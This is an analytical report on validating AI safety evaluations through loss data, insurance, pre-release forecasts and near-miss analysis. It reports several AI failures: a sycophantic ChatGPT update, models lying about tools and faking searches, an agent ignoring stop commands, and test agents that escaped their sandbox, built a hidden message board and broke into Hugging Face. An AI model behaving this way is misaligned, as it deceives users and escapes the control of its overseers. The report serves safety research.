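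Incident counts are also hard to compare over longer periods and between companies without data on how much the systems are used. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that recorded incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that large companies feature most often, as expected given their market share. The OECD found that incidents had fallen as a share of AI news, but that share depends partly on how much else journalists wrote about AI. Waymo's injury figures were persuasive because the company also published the miles its cars had driven.

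The rate of misuse should be calculated per attempt, or per account used for a certain kind of work, and usually only the developer can count these. Anthropic made a similar count when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the results could serve harmful as well as beneficial purposes. Repeating the search every few months with the same method would show a trend, but the company would still be counting research projects rather than harms, and it would miss researchers who hid their affiliation.

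### The case that loss data is already accumulating

There is a strong case that the gap in loss data is closing on its own for cybercrime, fraud and harm to vulnerable users. Prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-cloning software to take at least NT$900 million (about $28 million) from more than 20,000 victims. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes criminal uses of AI-generated content as well documented. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise treat crime and misuse as a present harm. Some of these harms are broadly similar to the cyber-attacks and manipulation that the European code covers.

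These records can also show that an evaluation was wrong, even when the rate of harm is unknown. If evaluators concluded that a model could not carry out most of an intrusion into a software company by itself, one well-documented case of the model doing so would prove them wrong. The developer's logs may show which steps the model performed and where a person had to intervene. Bank supervisors had less information, because an exception showed that a value-at-risk figure had been too low but not why.

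The dating apps are a good example of fraud that a test of one conversation at a time would probably miss. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the studio was deceiving people for money. Some users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Evaluators now know to look for this kind of fraud. User feedback can be even faster, as when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT within days in 2025.

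The criticism that mandated evaluations lack loss data is largely right for harms from AI systems already in use. The obstacle is mostly administrative. Developers know how much people use each model, and banks, police and hospitals know about the losses, but hardly anyone combines the two. Bengio and colleagues say there is still little systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are. A regulator could improve this by requiring developers to report usage and confirmed misuse for each model.

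### Biological weapons and loss of control

Some lessons from cybercrime should carry over to evaluations for biological weapons. If criminals repeatedly get a model to do things in cyberspace that its evaluators could not, the evaluators should suspect that they are also underestimating its abilities in biology, especially if they use similar methods to test both. Dangerous abilities in different fields may also depend on the same general reasoning ability. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help the new model gain dangerous abilities in biology even when the exchanges it is trained on contain little biology.

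An extortionist can do everything on a computer, finish in hours and make money, which is why many people try it. Making a biological weapon also requires materials, laboratory skill, and some means of producing and releasing the agent, and very few people attempt it. If one biology test rates a model as safe and another rates it as dangerous, the cybercrime record gives almost no reason to prefer either test, because the amount of ransomware could be the same whichever is right.

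Anthropic's biology cases do not fill this gap. The company says they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude's help, and intent is hard to judge because the work has legitimate purposes. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic's filter let most of the work through by design, because it targets help for novices with known weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Those safeguards make it even harder to judge the tests by outcomes.

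Records of ordinary use are even less informative about loss of control. The AI Incident Database includes a case in which an agent reportedly tried to delete a user's emails despite commands to stop, and in 2026 several models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Evaluators can learn from such visible failures, but a model that behaved well whenever it expected people to be watching would not produce them.

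The record also covers mainly models already in public use. MIT uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database and finds that only 2% of them concern events before deployment (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). Yet *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, where regulators can't see them. A loss of control could therefore begin where hardly anyone outside the company is collecting data.

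### Insurers as collectors of loss data

Insurers' records helped to show which computer-security measures work, and they could do the same for AI. Insurers also have a reason to judge risks accurately, because they lose money if they don't. But many insurers are still deciding whether to cover AI.

Until recently, insurance policies often covered harm from AI without saying so. The law firm Fenwick explains that a cyber policy might pay for a data breach that involved an AI system, and a technology-liability policy might pay for an AI tool's errors. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal describes three versions. In general liability policies, the broadest version excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI.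 The insurer Berkley had introduced an "absolute" exclusion in 2025 for policies covering directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans.

It is unclear how many policies now exclude damage from AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests to add such exclusions. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives an approval rate of just over 41%, but fewer than 1% of requests were rejected, so many may still have been awaiting a decision. Insurers also may not use the exclusions that regulators approve. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September.

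Companies can buy separate AI insurance policies, but *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally as saying that most have not bought one. Kenneally's company hopes to supply underwriters with evidence on AI risks, so she has an interest in the market's growth.

Insurance exclusions for AI harm reduce loss data as well as cover. A company that suffers an excluded loss has little reason to file a claim, so the insurer may never learn what happened. Claims for AI harm could therefore fall even if the harm increased.

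Insurers also have to set prices before they have many claims. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes an industry expert who says insurers need distinct claims to come in over time before they can decide what to cover. Armilla, which insures AI risks, says it uses evaluations of models and systems to anticipate losses when there is no historical data. This is a reasonable way to start, but if evaluations determine the premium, a low premium is not independent evidence that the evaluations are right. Insurers could use claims from errors that happen every month to correct both the evaluations and the premium, but they would have no such claims for a catastrophe that has never happened.

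Insurance might still make AI safer even if it doesn't produce a loss history. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that premiums, conditions and exclusions can reward careful companies. They also warn that many businesses rely on the same few models, so one failure could lead to claims from all those businesses at once. They suggest that a large incident could create a market for catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. The bonds' prices would be useful forecasts, but until a disaster happened they would be based on much the same evidence as the premiums.

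Insurance against the largest losses may be unavailable at any reasonable price. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Insurance had also not fully covered the company's copyright settlement.

A law could require AI developers to carry insurance, which would stop insurers and developers from avoiding each other. A regulator could then make insurers report claims in a common format, along with the number of insured firms and how much people use their models. Insurers would also have a financial reason to question a flattering evaluation. For fraud and data theft, this could produce useful claim rates within a few years.

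Nuclear power is the obvious precedent for insuring against catastrophic harm. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to carry insurance and caps their liability at the maximum coverage the industry can obtain. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap does not limit the damage an accident could do. They also cite research finding that insurers increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they govern themselves as well as by whether they follow the rules. Compulsory AI insurance would probably work similarly for the worst risks. Insurers would inspect developers more closely and ask harder questions about their tests, but they would have no more catastrophic losses to learn from than anyone else.

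## Predictions made before release and checked afterwards

A developer can check some of its evaluations soon after release, because common faults in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users appear within days. To do this, the developer has to write down before release how often it expects each fault to occur, then count how often it does. An insurer, by comparison, may wait years for enough claims to check whether a premium was set correctly.

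### How to backtest an AI evaluation

A developer can backtest an AI model the way supervisors backtested value-at-risk. Before release, the developer picks a measurable behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, and predicts how often the new model will do it. It also fixes the measuring procedure so that nobody can adjust it later. After release, it applies the same procedure to a sample of real conversations and scores how far off the prediction was.

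The Brier score is a common measure for yes-or-no predictions. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores zero, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a developer makes three forecasts about a new model's first month.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
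| The model falsely claims finished work in over 1 in 1,000 replies | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| It produces hateful content more often than the old model | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Outsiders publish a way round most of its safeguards | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The Brier score is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.14. If outsiders had published such a method, the third error would have been 0.81 and the score about 0.40, worse than forecasting 50% every time. Three forecasts are far too few for judging a developer, because one surprise can triple the score.

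The Brier score also hardly registers mistakes about rare events. If a developer predicts that a fault will occur in 2 replies per 100,000 and it occurs in 35, the squared error in the rate is about one ten-millionth, although the forecast was wrong by a factor of more than 17. For rare faults it is better to compare the two rates as a ratio, or to use a logarithmic score. If q is the forecast rate and r the observed one, the logarithmic score is

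−[r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q)],

which penalises a forecaster heavily for calling something almost impossible when it then happens.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI researchers described a method for making such forecasts in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues followed with a fuller study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off just after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply. Another model graded these replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, and the share of replies showing each behaviour became its forecast rate. After release, the same grader examined the new model's replies to real users.

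The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made without knowledge of the outcome, which the researchers measured from the 7th to the 21st day after release. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
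|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

When lying about tools more than tripled, the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error across releases of a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past. In the 13 comparable cases where a fault became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the existing tests 7 times.

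The simulation had more difficulty beating a much cruder forecast, that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like its predecessor. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was about the same on the logarithmic score that the researchers had registered in advance. Williams and colleagues point out that it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation because it selects cases by their outcome, and the forecast of no change was wrong by at least that factor in all of them. Still, a developer who mainly fears a sudden change for the worse needs a method that can predict one.

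The worst error was an underestimate, the more dangerous kind. It concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it tripled. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulator. Because the users were the same, any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulator. The researchers concluded that with a perfect simulator, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main fault, a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software that served real users. The forecasts for later models should show whether they identified the fault correctly.

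Even this unusually careful study made its final predictions after release. The team registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, but improved the simulator afterwards and filed new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day. They then corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing their predictions with, which made the simulation look worse. They published all three sets of results, which is honest practice. But a regulator who wanted a backtest would have to require the final forecast before release, because few developers would be as scrupulous if they risked a fine.

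The shared grader is a more serious weakness. If it misses a subtle lie in the simulation, it will also miss that lie in real use, and the forecast will look accurate. Several of the categories also depend on reading the model's written reasoning, so a model that learned to hide its intentions could pass both times. A bank's trading loss did not depend on the bank's model in this way.

The method has two advantages over ordinary tests: models rarely recognise it as a test, and the conversations aren't built around dangers somebody has already imagined. Williams and colleagues report that an automated search of simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. This is a single success, found in retrospect, and the fault was fairly common.

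OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The study left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Those exclusions might well cover a careful criminal. None of the 20 categories deals specifically with biological weapons or cyber-attacks.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because an agent's next step depends on files and networks that have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI had a second model imitate the agent's tools, with access to the code as it stood at the time and to records of earlier tool use. Another model then tried to pick the real transcript from a pair, and it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

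*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, because outsiders cannot see private chats. Predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for a regulator to notice a gross misstatement about ordinary chat, but much less useful for agents. In six categories the researchers linked to agents' work, such as misreporting whether a task was complete, errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. The researchers also ran 15 models from four companies on WildChat but could check only OpenAI's against real use. Both studies come from OpenAI, and Williams and colleagues urge other developers to run the same check on their own data.

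### Extrapolating to the rarest failures

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such failures before any had occurred.

Most tests record only whether a dangerous request succeeded. Jones and colleagues measured each request's elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer when asked once. Two requests may both fail in a test even if one would succeed once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. The first is a warning that a pass-or-fail test would miss, so measuring p can yield much more information from a small test than the rule of three does.

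The method looks at how quickly p rises among the most effective requests. Each request gets a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the share of requests scoring above a high value s follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln P(ψ > s) ≈ b − ks.

Let p_n be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. The share above it is 1/n, and substituting this into the line gives

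−ln p_n ≈ C × n^(−1/k), where C = e^(−b/k).

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p_n by the same factor. The researchers estimated k and b from the ten highest scores in a test.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, −ln p is 10 for the one-in-100 request (p = 0.0045%) and 8 for the one-in-1,000 request (p = 0.034%). Each tenfold increase in rarity then multiplies −ln p by 0.8. For the one-in-a-million request, −ln p would be 8 × 0.8³, or about 4.1, which makes p about 1.7%. An attacker who found that request would get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, though no request in the original test came close to that rate.

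To test the method, the team generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how effective the most effective request among tens of thousands would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the team's extreme-value method.

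Most of these trials measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller trial sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. There, the method predicted whether the best request would work more than half the time, and it was right in 75% of cases.

Jones and colleagues never tested a forecast for more than 500,000 requests, so figures for millions or billions are extrapolations. Banks extrapolated in a similar way when they estimated once-in-a-thousand-years losses from five years of data. Unlike the banks, though, researchers can easily generate more requests, so they can at least check the curve a little beyond the sample.

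The forecasts rest on the assumption that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. That is reasonable for ordinary users if the developer samples from recent traffic. But attackers study a model and change their approach until something works, and Jones and colleagues did not test the method against such attackers. A single new trick could make every request in the tail more effective. For deliberate misuse, the method therefore estimates only how well the model will resist attacks the developer already knows how to write.

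### The flattering version of ChatGPT

OpenAI had favourable test results, but no numerical forecast to score, when it released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how badly those results misled the company. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when that was bad for them. It endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

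The company concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, contradicting the evaluations unusually quickly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI had run its usual tests of ability and safety, and had given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had reported that the model felt "slightly off", but managers overruled them because the results were good. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. The trial with users was misleading because people tend to approve of flattery. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial favored much the same behavior as the training.

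Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception as possible reasons to stop a launch, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to let volunteers try some versions early. The company made these substantial changes within about a week, though no law required them.

Use after release revealed what the tests had missed this quickly because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations and anyone could recognise it. Problems that take longer to develop are harder to detect this way. OpenAI's later study of 20 behaviours included a related problem, encouraging users to depend on the chatbot emotionally. OpenAI still underestimated its frequency in GPT-5.4 by a factor of three, forecasting 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies when the observed rate was 32.1.

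### Expert forecasts of an epidemic

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. The experts thought that combining safeguards on models with compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders could bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

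Most of the forecasters did not expect a model to reach that level before 2030. When the institute had the test run, it found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done so. The error in the capability forecast was clear within months.

The forecast of risk is harder to check. In a year without an epidemic, the squared error is 0.000009 for the forecast of 0.3% and 0.000225 for the forecast of 1.5%, so the Brier score barely distinguishes them. If one of the two is right, it would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

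The failed capability forecast doesn't show whether the risk forecast is right either. By the experts' own reasoning, the yearly risk without new safeguards should now be five times their original figure. But since they misjudged how soon a model would pass the test, they may also have overestimated or underestimated how much passing it raises the risk. The result does suggest that regulators should distrust reassuringly distant dates in developers' forecasts, including the forecast that the European code requires for the next capability tier.

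### METR's check of a risk report

A published claim about risk can also be wrong about the present. Anthropic said in a risk report released in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The speed matters because a company whose models help build their successors may reach dangerous capabilities before its tests and safeguards are ready.

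METR read a private version of the report and found it less confident than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was that research had sped up by a factor of just under two, and the company thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", so the public wording understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

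METR had objected to Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, too. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys like Anthropic's. It also said the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research by itself.

For its own estimate, METR spent 11 weeks examining performance data, computing use, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Given that range, METR could not be certain whether the company had passed a factor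 of two, even with its unusual access.

METR corrected a statement about risk in under three months, without waiting for harm to occur, but only because Anthropic let it see the data. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Other researchers therefore cannot repeat the check. METR was also comparing a claim with data that already existed, which is closer to an audit than a backtest. Anthropic could make a backtest possible by predicting in each report how fast its research will be going by the next one.

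### Which predictions can be scored within months

Predictions about common faults are the easiest to check. A fault that occurs in 1 reply in 10,000 would appear about 70 times in a sample as large as the one for GPT-5.4, which is enough to measure its rate to within about 25% after two weeks. A forecast that a model will not pass some test before a given date can turn out to be wrong as soon as a new model comes out. An outsider with access can check a claim about the pace of research within a few months.

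Predictions about deliberate misuse can only be partly checked. Testers can find out whether a model gives dangerous answers to known kinds of request, but they cannot sample the requests of future attackers. Estimates of an attacker's chance of causing mass deaths cannot be scored on any useful timescale.

A regulator could require developers to register forecasts for common faults before each release and publish the forecast errors afterwards. This would cost little, because large developers already have the conversations and the graders, and it would expose careless evaluators fairly quickly. But a good record on everyday faults is not evidence about catastrophes. Banks also had quiet years before the financial crisis that began in 2007.

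## Near misses and accident precursors

Near misses are events that went badly wrong but stopped short of disaster. They are more serious than the everyday faults a developer can count within weeks, and studying them doesn't require waiting for a catastrophe. Aviation and nuclear regulators have studied such events since the 1970s because disasters in their industries are too rare to learn much from. AI developers began to accumulate similar cases in 2026, when models under test broke into other companies' computers.

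### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots had good reason not to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports. In the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what happened. An analyst reads it, sometimes phones the reporter for details, and removes anything that would identify the people involved. NASA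 alerts the FAA to urgent hazards and publishes a selection of the anonymised reports in a searchable database.

The FAA waives fines and suspensions for inadvertent violations if the person reported them within ten days and has no recent record of violations. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. People have filed more than two million reports.

These reports are useful for learning how things go wrong, for example because of a confusing chart or two flights with similar call signs. NASA warns that they cannot show how often such problems occur, because reporting is voluntary. As with AI incident databases, a rise in reports may only mean that more people are reporting.

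### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. A misleading water-level reading led the operators to think the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they realised the valve was open and stopped the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the core was not damaged.

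Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, wrote in February 1978 that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core, and he proposed new instructions for operators. His memo stalled in the company's internal discussions. On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, which was running at 97% of full power. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but this time the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

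The Davis-Besse event revealed both the mechanical fault and the human error 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, by Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), observes that the industry had the relevant safety information but that it never reached the people who could have acted on it.

### How the precursor calculation works

In 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, a review panel advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse precursors systematically. After the accident, the commission set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which still runs. Plants must report certain failures, and analysts estimate how close each one came to damaging the core. An event counts as a precursor if the probability of core damage, given what had already gone wrong, was at least one in a million, and as a significant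 precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. Davis-Besse had another significant precursor in 2002, when inspectors found that acid had corroded a large cavity in the reactor's lid.

To find the conditional probability, analysts take the failures that happened as given and work out what else would have had to fail. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two backup generators does not start. If the second generator fails 5% of the time, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in 20% of those cases, the conditional probability is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01.

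The analysts can then estimate the yearly risk for the whole fleet. If event i has conditional probability p_i and the fleet has run for T reactor-years, the estimated rate of core damage is

λ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_n) / T.

Here is an invented example for 100 reactors over five years, which makes 500 reactor-years.

| Event | Number | Conditional probability of core damage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
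| Power loss with a failed generator | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Relief valve stuck open | 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Safety pump out of service | 30 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 33 | | 0.015 |

Dividing 0.015 by 500 gives 0.00003, or one core-damage accident in about 33,000 reactor-years. The rule of three, using only the absence of accidents, would give an upper bound of one in 167. The precursor estimate is much more informative because it also uses knowledge of the plant, including how often generators fail and how crews respond, so its accuracy depends on that knowledge. If crews fail to restore power 40% of the time instead of 20%, the first event contributes 0.02 and the estimated risk rises by two-thirds.

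The method can also count the same risk twice. Suppose a certain kind of power loss happens 1,000 times and damages the core in 1% of cases. If analysts count each of the ten accidents as 1 and each of the 990 harmless cases as 0.01, the total is 19.9, almost double the true number of accidents. They can avoid this by counting every power loss as 0.01, including the ten that damaged the core, though it is tempting to count those as 1.

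### The first study and the industry's reply

Minarick and Kukielka (1982) published the programme's first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. Their estimates of the risk of severe core damage ranged from one in 590 to one in 220 per reactor-year. The best-known earlier estimate, from the government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, was about one in 20,000.

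Three events contributed most of the total: Three Mile Island, a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, and an electrical failure at Rancho Seco in California in 1978. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations replied that the estimates were far too high. It objected that the study relied on generic plant models and underestimated operators' ability to recover from failures with whatever equipment still worked.

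Later experience fits a much lower rate than the 1982 estimates. American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another core-damage accident. Even at the lower end of the 1982 range, the chance of such a record would be about 0.1%. This doesn't settle the dispute, because plants changed their equipment and training after Three Mile Island, so the 1982 figures may have been roughly right for the 1970s but wrong afterward. The dispute was still useful because both sides had to say which barriers they were counting on and how often those would fail.

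### Whether near misses predict accidents

Safety managers have long hoped for a simpler method than modeling every plant. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every serious injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many managers concluded that reducing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion.

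Fred Manuele (2011) disputed this in *Reviewing Heinrich*. Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's original records have not survived. Manuele also cited American insurance data showing that the cheapest injury claims had fallen much faster than the most expensive, although a fixed ratio implies they should fall together. Heinrich's defenders can reply that he meant accidents of the same kind. That claim is more reasonable, but it only helps if you know which small accidents share a cause with the large ones.

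BP's refinery at Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180 in March 2005, is a notorious example of counting the wrong incidents. The US Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that managers had relied on the rate of personal injuries, which was well below the industry average. Injuries such as falls and cuts have little to do with the risk of overfilling a tower with flammable liquid, which led to the explosion. There had been relevant warnings of that risk, as flammable vapour had escaped from the same vent stack at least eight times in the previous decade and the tower had often been too full during start-ups.

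The evidence from airlines is also mixed. In *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major American airlines and found that those with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, slightly lower passenger death rates. Incident rates therefore would not have helped passengers choose a safer airline. However, fatal crashes were too rare for a precise comparison, and careful airlines may record more incidents.

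Near misses may still help an airline that acts on them. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) followed American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other companies, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of danger.

### Why people read near misses as successes

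Two of the same researchers had found a likely reason in earlier experiments. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to assess the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one and well above the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk, because the risk felt smaller to them.

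Organisations can make this mistake repeatedly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The seals were not supposed to erode at all, so each case was evidence against the design. But every shuttle came back, and managers came to regard some erosion as acceptable. Barkett and colleagues stress that this can happen without anyone being reckless. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted to delay because of the cold had to prove that flying was unsafe, when those who wanted to fly should have had to prove it was safe.

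The paper argues that AI companies face the same pressures. They compete to release models quickly, and each release without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter tests before the next. Safety staff may also lack the authority to stop a launch.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence of normalised deviance becomes complete only after a disaster, and that what they observe at AI companies also fits organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They propose checking whether changes to companies' safety policies follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest that deviance is becoming normal. Nobody has yet done that analysis, but companies' published policies would make it possible.

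### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into computer systems, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The models ran as agents, taking actions over long periods without a person directing each step. They had no authorised internet access, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to their test.

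Warnings had begun two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents in an internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload the internal service, and the security team opens an incident |
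| 8 July | After repairs, agents regain internet access and rebuild their message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the break-in to its own tests, and discloses this the next day |

The June alert comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and the other entries come from OpenAI's account. In July, the security team fixed what looked like an ordinary fault, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board or understand what it meant for agents to communicate this way.

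This looks more like Davis-Besse than Challenger, because on OpenAI's account one team had information that the decision-makers lacked. The June decision is harder to classify, because staff saw an alert and judged that the evaluation could go on. They may have misread a new kind of event, or they may have become used to agents misbehaving. A METR report published in May had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against users' intentions at four companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

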